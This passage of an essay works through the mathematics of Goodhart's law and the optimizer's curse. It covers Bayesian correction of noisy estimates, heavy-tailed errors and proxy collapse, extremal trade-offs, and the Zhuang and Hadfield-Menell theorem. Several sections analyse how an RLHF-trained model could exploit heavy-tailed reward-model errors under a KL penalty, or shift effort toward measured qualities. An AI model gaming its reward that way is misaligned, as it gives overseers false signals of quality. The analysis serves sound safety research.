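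In this example the decision maker can expect disappointment but loses nothing by picking the highest estimate, because all the options are equally good. When the true values differ, picking the highest estimate helps. Smith and Winkler published revised figures in a correction to their paper (2007), after an error was found in the original simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), but the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. If the values are two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 and the success rate rises to 92%. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will yield, and that the choice itself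 need not be a bad one.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can be worse than choosing at random when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions have a true value of $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five have a true value of −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, so the chosen action has an expected value of about −$17, compared with −$5 for a random pick from the ten.

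This result is below average, but it does not contradict the proof. The errors average zero for good and bad actions alike, so they are uncorrelated with true value, but they are not independent of it because the bad actions have much larger errors.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate by Bayesian methods before choosing. With a normal prior for the true values and normal errors, the corrected value is

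prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

This correction adjusts the estimates for regression to the mean before the agent chooses. If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, it removes the expected disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example with ten actions, some estimates are noisier than others, so the correction changes the choice. With a prior mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, which match the ten true values, an estimate of $100 for one of the noisy actions shrinks to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 for one of the less noisy actions barely changes.

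Arbital cautions that the remedy assumes the prior and the error variances are correct. If the decision maker has underestimated the noise somewhere, a search over a very large number of options will tend to find those that look best because of that mistake. The remedy is therefore most reliable when there are few options and the decision maker knows which estimates to distrust.

### Is regression to the mean a case of Goodhart's law?

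*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong post, objects that regression to the mean isn't a true case of Goodhart's law. The tallest person is probably not the best basketball player, but taller people are still better players on average. Height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure among the very tall. The law is supposed to describe a measure that stops working or a regularity that collapses, and neither has happened here. The post favours reserving the term for failures that go beyond the error anyone should expect from an imperfect measure.

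Manheim and Garrabrant take the opposite view. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They consider regression the most fundamental kind because it affects every inexact measure.

Whether the relationship between a proxy and V collapses depends on how one measures it. Take a proxy equal to V + D, with D as the error. Each extra unit of the proxy raises expected V by half a unit, among extreme states as well as ordinary ones, so by this measure the relationship does not collapse. But the correlation between the proxy and V falls from 0.71 over all states to 0.32 among the top 1 in 44 by proxy score, and to 0.21 among the top 1 in 32,000. A proxy that ranks ordinary states fairly well is therefore a poor guide to which of the highest-scoring states is best. The LessWrong post mentions this decline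 but expresses doubt that it is what people mean by the law.

The objection is largely right about harm. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the goal's expected value is still higher among the selected states than among the rest. Arbital concedes that when a proxy and a goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is the best strategy for someone who can see only the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who distinguish useless optimisation from harmful optimisation, find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normal.

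Regression can still lead to a harmful decision when someone takes a high score at face value. Suppose people know their current state has a V of 4, and they find a one-in-a-million alternative that scores 6.72 on the proxy V + D. They move, expecting to gain 2.72. The expected V of the new state is 3.36, so on average they lose 0.64. They would have stayed if they had applied the Bayesian correction, which here means halving the score.

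## Third check: how heavy the tails are

If D and V are independent, selecting hard on V + D never lowers expected V below its average. If both are also normally distributed, expected V rises without limit as selection gets harder. But if extreme values of D become rare slowly enough, harder selection eventually gains nothing for V.

As in the second check, D can be either an agent's drive or a proxy's error.

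### Compromise or one-sided extremes

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain the difference by looking for the most likely combination of V and D that gives a high total. Suppose D and V are independent standard normals, and a state needs a total of 6. A standard normal has density proportional to exp(−x²/2) at x, so a state with 3 of each has a density proportional to exp(−9), and a state with 6 of one and none of the other has a density proportional to exp(−18). The even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so most states with a total of 6 have a good deal of V.

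In this check, both densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly. A total of 100 made of two fifties has a density proportional to exp(−14.1), compared with exp(−10) for 100 of one and none of the other. The one-sided state is now about 60 times as likely as the compromise. If D and V have identical distributions, about half of the states with very high totals get almost all of the total from V, and the other half get it from D.

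For densities of the form exp(−|x|ᶜ), the compromise is more likely than the one-sided states when c > 1 and less likely when c < 1.

In the one-sided case, a modest advantage for D is enough for nearly all the optimisation pressure to go into producing D rather than V. Suppose that reaching 50 units of V is as improbable as reaching 100 units of D. A total of 100 made entirely of D is then about 60 times as likely as one made entirely of V, and this ratio grows without limit as the total rises.

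### The theorem and its conditions

A distribution has a heavy tail if e^(sx) × Pr(D > x) grows without limit for every positive s, however small. Kwa and colleagues prove that

E[V | V + D ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

under three conditions:

1. D and V are independent, and V has a finite average.
2. D is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent draws of D add up to more than x must approach twice the chance that a single draw exceeds x. In other words, when the sum of two draws is enormous, one of the draws is almost always responsible.
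3. V has a sufficiently lighter tail than D. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(D > t) must go to zero.

This is the outcome that they call catastrophic.

An example with two states and a threshold of 10 shows why this happens. A state with V = 0 needs a D of at least 10 to pass, and a state with V = 3 needs only 7. If D is standard normal, the second state is about 170 billion times as likely to pass. If the chance that D exceeds x falls like 1/x³, the second state is only (10/7)³ = 2.9 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 1,000 it is less than 1% more likely. Passing then barely depends on V, so the states that pass have nearly the same V as the rest.

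Without the third condition, the theorem can fail even when D has the heavier tail. Suppose Pr(V > t) falls like t⁻ᵃ and Pr(D > t) falls like t⁻ᵇ, with a larger than b. Among the states that pass, a share of roughly t^(b−a) do so because V is about t. These states add about t × t^(b−a) to the average of V. If a exceeds b by more than 1, this contribution shrinks to zero as t grows, and the theorem applies. If a exceeds b by only 0.5, the contribution grows like √t, so expected V rises without limit. If V has the heavier tail by a large enough margin, the average of D returns to normal and V supplies nearly all of the score.

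The companion theorem covers light tails. If Pr(D > t + 1) / Pr(D > t) goes to zero as t grows, and V has a finite average and no upper limit, then expected V grows without limit. To see why, consider any level c. A state with V below c passes with probability at most Pr(D > t − c), and a state with V above c + 1 passes with probability at least Pr(D > t − c − 1). The ratio of the first probability to the second goes to zero, so states with V below c become a vanishing fraction of those that pass, however high c is.

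### How much selection is too much

When V is standard normal and independent of D, an exact formula covers both theorems:

E[V | V + D > t] = (density of V + D at t) / Pr(V + D > t)

To derive it, let p(v) = Pr(D > t − v), the chance that a state with V = v passes. For a standard normal V, integration by parts gives E[V × p(V)] = E[p′(V)]. The derivative p′(v) is the density of D at t − v, and its average over V is the density of the score at t. Dividing both sides by the share of states that pass gives the result.

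Statisticians call the right-hand side the hazard rate. It measures how quickly the pool of passing states shrinks as the threshold rises. If D is standard normal, the rate climbs roughly as t. If D has an exponential tail, exp(−λx), the rate levels off at λ, and so does expected V. If the tail of D thins like 1/x³, the rate falls roughly as 3/t.

The table compares two drives, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One is normally distributed, and the other follows a rescaled Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls like 1/x³.

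| Share of states selected by V + D | Expected V if D is normal | Expected V if D is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| 1 in 203 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 877 | 2.36 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 4,500 | 2.66 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 37,000 | 3.01 | 0.15 |

In both cases V has a correlation of 0 with D and 0.71 with the score, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Both also give almost the same expected V under mild selection. But with the heavy-tailed drive, expected V peaks when the agent keeps roughly one state in 30, and every further increase in selection pressure lowers it.

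### Limited goals and feedback loops

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same sum with particular pairs of distributions. They ask whether V and the score M = V + D are still correlated among the states with the highest M. When V lies between 0 and 1 and D has an exponential tail, stricter selection raises the average V of the selected states only up to a certain threshold. Beyond that threshold, their average V stays constant and the correlation among them is exactly zero.

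A power-law error gives a worse result. As an example, let V be uniform between 0 and 1, and let D be at least 0.1, with Pr(D > x) = (0.1/x)³. The score M has a correlation of 0.96 with V, which most people would consider excellent. Keeping the top 8% of states by M gives an average V of about 0.92. For any threshold m of 1.1 or more, weighting each V by its chance of passing gives

E[V | M ≥ m] = m / (2m − 1)

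The average V falls as m rises, from 0.67 at m = 2, which one state in 2,700 reaches, to 0.56 at m = 5, which one in 89,000 reaches. The average for a state picked at random is 0.5.

In this range, V and M are negatively correlated among the selected states. El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute this to a property of power laws, which is that a draw above a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. At m = 2, a state with V = 1 needs a D of at least 1, and its M averages 2.5. A state with V = 0 needs a D of at least 2, and its M averages 3. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the states with less V.

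El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that when both quantities follow power laws, this negative correlation appears whenever the error has the heavier tail. However, the constant in their formula changes sign when the exponents differ by less than 1, and they prove its sign only for larger differences. The dividing line is therefore a difference of 1, as in the third condition of the theorem.

They also tried a log-normal error with a limited V. Numerically, the average V rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high. They could not prove this, and they warn that rounding errors affect the calculation. If the second rise is real, it can't last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the theorem implies that the average V eventually returns to its level before selection. Reaching that point may take more selection than any real process could apply.

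El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors arise when an algorithm changes the environment it operates in. They illustrate this with a simulated recommender system whose user's tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers' measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored best on the measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. They call the simulation suggestive and do not treat it as compelling evidence about real systems.

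### Penalties for straying from a starting point

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high predicted rewards. The safeguard is the penalty mentioned in the second check for straying from the original model, known as the base model. It is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

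KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the base model give to a text x, and the sum runs over all texts. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often writes texts that the base model would almost never write.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the base model have a heavy tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. Such a model copies the base model, except that it slightly raises the probability of texts with a reward above some huge level t, to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward.

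Suppose the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ and c is 10. If t is 1,000, the new model produces these texts once in 100 replies, and the divergence is about 0.15. If t is a million, it produces them once in 100,000 replies, and the divergence is about 0.0003. By contrast, if rewards under the base model followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

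If V has a light tail, a divergence close to zero keeps V's average close to its average under the base model. The penalty keeps the two models similar, but the enormous reward comes entirely from error. A penalty based on chi-squared divergence avoids this weakness.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. They worry more about what happens when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A model might be able to adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, the model loses less reward by lowering quality than by exploiting less often, so it lowers quality to keep the divergence at the target.

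A bounded reward rules out the heavy tail but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

They also measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal in two of the three tests, but the result for Starling on random sequences was ambiguous.

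Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so the check also included a search for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama 7B-chat would almost never have produced it. A model that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The heavy-tailed construction requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small divergence.

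The evidence is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also does not guarantee a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in V and in the error could cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that training hard against small reward models eventually made answers worse. Independent errors with light tails should not cause this decline, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those reward models depended on the quality of the answers.

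### Unbiased errors that depend on V

If the error D is not independent of V, a light tail is no longer enough. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and D is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. D has mean 0 at every value of V, so it is uncorrelated with V, and its tail is light at every value of V.

If D had a variance of 4 at every level of V, expected V would be roughly a fifth of the threshold and would grow without limit as the threshold rose. In the counterexample, expected V stays below 1 because a very high score nearly always comes from a large D, as in a similar example in the second check, and here D can be large only when V is between −1 and 1.

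Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0, but it is actually 1. Within the range, a state with a higher V needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, and its advantage grows as the threshold rises. A high threshold t multiplies the weight on each V by about exp(tV/4), which shifts the states that pass towards the upper edge of the range. Expected V is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.78 at 20. They are still right on their main point, that expected V stops growing because the errors became smaller for the best and worst states.

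Light-tailed errors therefore allow V to grow only if the errors favour good states as much as mediocre ones. Under strong selection, for example, a judge who assesses excellent work accurately but is easily fooled by mediocre work would mostly pick mediocre work.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome can be far worse. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, yet expected V goes to minus infinity as selection on V + D becomes stricter.

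V is never positive in this construction. Its distance below zero, h, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. At each level of V, the error has an even chance of being a fixed negative number or a draw from a power law, and the two are balanced to give the required mean and variance. The chance that the error exceeds x falls like x to the power of

−(3 + 1/(1 + h))

The size of this exponent is 4 when V = 0, 3.5 when V = −1, and 3.1 when V = −9. The error has the same average and spread at every value of V, but its tail is heaviest where V is worst.

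Two things determine which states pass a high threshold m. States far below zero are rare, with a frequency proportional to exp(−h), but each has a better chance of a huge error, roughly proportional to exp(−ln m / (1 + h)). The product of the two is largest when h + ln m / (1 + h) is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + h = √(ln m), so the states that pass cluster around

V ≈ 1 − √(ln m)

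V has no lower limit, but it falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 or less, a threshold of 8,000 brings V to only about −2, even though fewer than one state in a trillion passes. Reaching −9 takes a threshold of about 10⁴³. The theorem refutes the general claim that an uncorrelated error is harmless under selection, but this construction would hardly affect any real process that draws states at random.

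Harm comes much sooner if the spread of the error can also grow as V gets worse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* asks readers to find an unbiased error that drives expected V to minus infinity. In one solution, V is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. D is zero when V is positive. When V is negative, D is equally likely to be V² − V or −(V² − V). In the first of these cases, the score V + D equals V².

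A score of 25 therefore requires either a V of at least 25 or a V of −5 or lower with a lucky coin flip. The first has a probability of about 7 in a trillion, and the second about 1 in 600. Almost all the states that pass are bad, with an average V of about −6.

In both constructions, the average of D is the same at every level of V. The first check requires the reverse, that the average of V is the same at every level of D, and only that condition makes selection on D harmless. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, an agent that selected on D alone would also drive expected V to minus infinity. Someone who checks that good and bad states satisfy a drive equally well on average has therefore checked the wrong condition.

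### Dependence that correlation would reveal, and dependence that helps

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse two other kinds of dependence. In the first, V and D are jointly normal with any covariance between them. For a high threshold m, the expected V of the states that pass is approximately

m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, D)) / (Var(V) + Var(D) + 2Cov(V, D))

They assume that V varies more than D, which makes this expression positive, so V grows without limit, as it does under independence. If D varies more than V and the covariance is negative enough, the expression is negative and selection drives V down without limit. But V and the score are then also negatively correlated in ordinary states, so measuring their correlation there would reveal the danger.

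In their second case, V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and

Pr(D > x | V = v) = exp(−v × ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1))

for x above a minimum η. A large V makes a large D very unlikely. Averaged over V, the chance that D exceeds x is (η/x)^(b−1), which is a heavy-tailed power law. Among the states where D exceeds x, V again follows an exponential distribution, but its average is now (η/x)^(b−1). As the threshold rises, V falls towards zero, its minimum.

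Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that V falls faster when b is larger and D therefore has a lighter tail. This result depends on measuring pressure by the threshold, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results. The average V equals the share of states selected, so an agent that keeps the top 1% by D ends up with an average V of 0.01, whatever the value of b. With a lighter tail, fewer states pass a given threshold, so the average V at that threshold is lower. D is also negatively correlated with V here, so the first check would normally catch this case.

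Dependence between D and V can also help. In the first check's example of a shared random factor, D and V are uncorrelated and both have heavy tails. A very high V + D usually means the factor was large, which allows a large V as well as a large D. The expected V of a state with score s is exactly s/2, the same as for independent standard normals. Heavy tails lead to the catastrophic result when extreme values of D occur separately from those of V.

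### Are real errors anything like independent noise?

Critics of these theorems object mainly to the assumption that D is independent of V. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considered it implausible because the proxies people worry about behave differently in different situations. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world filled with lifeless copies of smiling faces. An expert can usually judge a proposal's quality by reading it, but not if its author is superhumanly good at manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such effects to resemble random noise.

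Thomas and Kwa largely concede this in the essay. They expect ambitious plans to have larger effects on the world and also to be harder to evaluate, so V and the error would both vary more among such plans. They add that dependence sometimes helps, since anyone can check a formal proof efficiently, however good it is. In the discussion of the essay, one of them defended independence as a starting point. He argued that the features that most inflate a rating, such as persuasive rhetoric or a trick that gets the rater to type a very large number, probably have little effect on V in either direction. He also expected the basic reasoning behind the proof to extend to cases where independence holds only approximately.

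This reply is plausible for ratings of documents, because a persuasive style takes little effort and can accompany good or bad content. It is less plausible for a drive that an agent satisfies by changing the world, because changes that satisfy the drive to an extreme degree are likely to affect other things.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the theorems to argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. They reason that nobody can write down human preferences as a formula, so nobody can work out the tail of the difference between those preferences and a training objective. They think a light tail is unlikely because this difference can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out.

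Not knowing how heavy the tail is is a good reason for caution, but not a reason to assume it is heavy. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they measured. Comparing tails is also not enough to predict the outcome, since unbiased errors with light tails can stop V from growing, and heavy-tailed errors that share a factor with V can leave its growth intact. The outcome depends on which states have the extreme values of D, and on whether those states are good or bad for some reason connected with the drive.

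## Fourth check: whether the drive and the values compete in extreme states

If D and V are independent across the states an agent draws from, selecting for D leaves expected V at its average. But a search for the highest D can still end in a state that may be unlike the ordinary ones and has far lower V than any of them. This often happens because the drive and the values need the same hours, money or land, and ordinary states have enough for both.

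### Extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures known as Goodhart's law into four kinds, building on a classification that Garrabrant proposed in 2017:

- Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean. Picking states by an imperfect score also picks states where the score's error is large.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a score breaks the link between the score and the goal. For example, a planner who relies on past wind speeds may build so many windmills that the wind slows down.
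- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people react to the score. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when states with an extreme score differ in kind from the states in which people observed the relation.

Extremal Goodhart can affect a drive even when nobody is trying to exploit it and nobody is mistaken about causes. The human taste for sugar is an example. Our ancestors lived where sugar was scarce and sweet foods tended to be nutritious. People who can get as much sugar as they like often eat far more than is good for them.

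Height and basketball are another example. Taller people are generally better at the game, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), would have struggled to play it. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Ordinary causes of tallness don't produce a height like that, so anyone that tall probably got there through some other cause, which also affects the body in other ways. Similarly, the only way to satisfy a drive to an extreme degree may be one that ordinary states never involve.

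### When a boundary takes over from a trend

In Garrabrant's mathematical example, a limit on what is possible overrides a strong correlation. Let D and V be standard normal quantities with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose only states with D² + V² < 25 are possible. On a graph, these states lie inside a circle of radius 5, which excludes only about one state in 5,000, so the correlation in a sample would still be about 0.8.

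Without the circle, V at a given level d of D would be normal with mean 0.8d and standard deviation 0.6. The circle cuts off every V above √(25 − d²). The expected V is then very nearly

0.8d − 0.6 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (√(25 − d²) − 0.8d) / 0.6

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z.

| Level of D | Highest V the circle allows | Expected V without the circle | Expected V with the circle |
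|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.58 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| 3.65 | 3.42 | 2.92 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 2.18 | 3.60 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 0.99 | 3.92 | 0.88 |
| approaching 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Expected V rises with D until D is about 3.65, and then falls to zero. (Garrabrant writes the limit on D² + V² as n and gives the end point as D = n, but the end point should be D = √n.) Only about one state in 14,000 lies beyond the peak. An agent that picks the highest D from a thousand random states will therefore usually score well on V, but an agent that searches for the highest possible D will end up near the point where V is 0.

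This example shows how a useful correlation can stop being useful, but not how an unrelated drive does harm. Even at the edge of the circle, V only returns to its average. If the correlation is zero, expected V is zero at every level of D, and the circle only narrows the range. At D = 4.9, V must lie between −0.99 and 0.99, which rules out both the best and the worst states. For V to fall below its ordinary level, there has to be a trade-off in which the boundary slopes so that the highest D is possible only with a low V.

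### Slack hides the trade-off

The first animal sanctuary has such a trade-off, because records and care draw on the same 100 staff hours a week:

hours of records + hours of care ≤ 100

At least 30 of these hours are spare in an ordinary week, so the limit had no effect in ten years of timesheets, and records and care could vary independently.

Suppose the manager starts from an average week, with 5 hours of records and 50 of care, and increases record-keeping. The first 45 extra hours can all come out of slack, so record-keeping can rise tenfold, to 50 hours, without reducing the animals' care. After that, every extra hour of records takes an hour from care, and the search ends with 100 hours of records and none of care. Among weeks without slack, the correlation between records and care is −1.

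Fifty hours is the best case, because a drive to keep records gives the manager no reason to use up the slack first. If a feeding round is easier to cancel than a tea break, a manager who cares only about records will cancel the feeding round. The tea breaks also count as slack only if nothing but the animals' welfare matters. If the staff's welfare matters too, the harm begins with the first cancelled break.

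The essay *Constructing Goodhart* offers a reason to expect little real slack in practice. It uses the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Adding machines makes more nails without changing their size, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould also makes more nails, but only by making each one smaller. If the factory had started with a random mould, its nails might just as well have been too big, and a smaller mould would then have improved both number and size.

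Real factories don't start with random moulds. People usually agree quickly to a change that improves one thing and harms nothing else. According to the essay, most real systems should therefore be near a Pareto optimum, where nothing that matters can improve unless something else gets worse. From there, improving one objective harms another, although the overall result can still improve for a while if, say, the factory was making too few nails.

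The argument is plausible for objectives that someone in the organisation is responsible for. It is weaker where no one looks for improvements, and many workplaces do waste time. But an agent powerful enough to search widely will use up such slack quickly, so starting with a lot of it only delays the conflict.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that maximise a proxy. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, but an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use a much less informative proxy and still improve on current performance.

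### The shape of the drive

A manager who also cares about the animals will not cut care to zero. How much care remains depends on how quickly extra hours of care and extra hours of record-keeping each decline in value.

Suppose that V is now the natural logarithm of the hours of care, ln(c), so an extra hour matters a great deal when the animals get little care and less when they get a lot. Suppose also that the manager values each hour of records, r, at 0.1, and maximises

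ln(c) + 0.1r, with r + c = 100

An extra hour of care is worth 1/c to the manager, and an extra hour of records is always worth 0.1. These are equal at c = 10, so the manager assigns 10 hours to care and 90 to records. V falls from ln(50) = 3.91 in an average week to ln(10) = 2.30. The manager sees this as a big improvement because the combined score rises from 4.41 to 11.30.

The condition 1/c = 0.1 doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so with 1,000 staff hours the manager would still assign 10 to care and the other 990 to records. With only 8 hours, an hour of care is always worth more than an hour of records, so the manager assigns all 8 to care, and a trial on that scale would show no sign of the drive.

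Suppose the drive also has diminishing returns, and the manager maximises ln(c) + 0.1 ln(r). At the maximum, an extra hour is worth the same whether it goes to care or records, so 1/c = 0.1/r and care gets ten times as many hours as records. That is about 91 hours out of 100, far more than the animals get in an ordinary week. With 1,000 hours, care would get about 909.

One might reply that the logarithmic drive is simply weaker. In an average week, with 5 hours of records, it values one more hour at only 0.1/5 = 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the other drive. Raising its weight to 0.5 makes the two equal at that point:

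| What the manager maximises | Value of an extra record hour in an average week | Care out of 100 hours | Care out of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(c) + 0.1r | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| ln(c) + 0.1 ln(r) | 0.02 | 91 | 909 |
| ln(c) + 0.5 ln(r) | 0.1 | 67 | 667 |

In an average week, the managers in the first and third rows would give up the same amount of care for a little more record-keeping. Given full control of the rota, one leaves the animals with 10 hours of care and the other with 67. So we need to know both how strongly an agent is attached to a drive in ordinary circumstances and whether that attachment fades as the agent gets more of what the drive is for.

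Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse a similar choice for AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and its evaluators measure only some of them. The agent is partly driven by the evaluation and partly by the right values. Its weight on a quality that the evaluators measure is

λ × (reward for that quality) + (1 − λ) × (true importance)

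and its weight on any other quality is only (1 − λ) × (true importance). The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the agent. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into the qualities that nobody measures, and usually puts in less. They present this as a case of a result from 1991 by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who found that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

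The agent always puts some effort into a neglected quality if the return on the first bit of effort is unlimited, as it is for ln(c) when c is near zero. Otherwise, it may abandon the quality entirely.

Diminishing returns can also keep the damage small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort put into it, and λ is 0.5. If the evaluators measure only one of them and reward it at its true importance, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. It splits 100 units of effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50. The total quality is √80 + √20 = 13.4, only about 5% below the best possible total of 14.1. Wang and Huang's theorem compares the result with the best possible one, so it does not show that the agent makes things worse than they were.

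### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

The sanctuary is one example of a trade-off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out general conditions under which optimisation with a trade-off ends badly. They describe a state by a list of attributes, such as hours of care, and assume the following:

1. V is continuous and increases with every attribute.
2. A state is possible only if its cost, C, is at most zero. The cost is also continuous and increases with every attribute.
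3. Each attribute has a lower bound.
4. The agent maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

They first show that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its lower bound, the agent could reduce it slightly, which would free up resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the agent could not already have been at its maximum.

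The theorem's first result covers the sanctuary, even though V does not increase with hours of records. Neth points out that the proof of this result requires only the proxy, not V, to increase with the attributes the proxy includes.

Reaching a lower bound need not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds a condition on V. For every level u, the states with C ≤ 0 and V ≥ u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, the agent eventually pushes V below any given level u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, an agent can push some proxy to its maximum while V keeps returning to a fixed level.

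The sanctuary illustrates the idea behind the proof. In a week with at least 40 hours of care, the most record-keeping possible is 60 hours. Taking one hour away from care makes 61 possible. A manager who keeps raising the record-keeping must therefore eventually pass 60, and from then on the animals get less than 40 hours of care. The same reasoning works for any other number of hours of care. In the general proof, compactness guarantees a highest proxy score among the states with V ≥ u, and giving up a little of an omitted attribute makes a higher score possible.

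Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. As the system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality, V rises at first and then falls.

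The system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality, and zero diversity and well-being, for a total of about 14.1. That is a loss if it started with a total of 16 (1, 1, 7 and 7), but a gain if it started with 12 (1, 1, 5 and 5). The example also cannot produce the unlimited losses of the main theorem, because squares grow for negative numbers too, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

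An agent that has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged can't do this kind of harm. At the sanctuary, a manager who had to keep care at 50 hours would raise record-keeping to 50 and stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such an agent's gains on a suitably chosen proxy are true gains, but they note that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

### Can everything improve at once?

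Some readers object that the model makes mutual gains impossible. They argue that if every attribute has a cost, the model has no room for a more efficient design or a deal that benefits both sides of a dispute, though both are common in real life.

This objection rests on a misreading of the assumption about cost. The possible states include those with C below zero, where resources are going to waste. An agent in such a state can raise every attribute at once, as the sanctuary's manager can by spending 10 idle hours on 5 of records and 5 of care. A gain on one attribute requires a loss on another only when C reaches zero. The objection does give good reason to expect that optimisation will often help at first, but the theorem is about where optimisation ends, and an agent that keeps raising its proxy eventually runs out of waste to eliminate.

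A sounder version of the objection targets the assumption that cost always increases with each attribute. Under that assumption, more of one thing can never make more of another possible. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the distinction economists draw between substitutes, where effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements, where it lowers that cost. Strong complements violate the assumption. For example, at the second sanctuary in the first check, staff who spent 5 hours on records had more time for care than staff who kept none.

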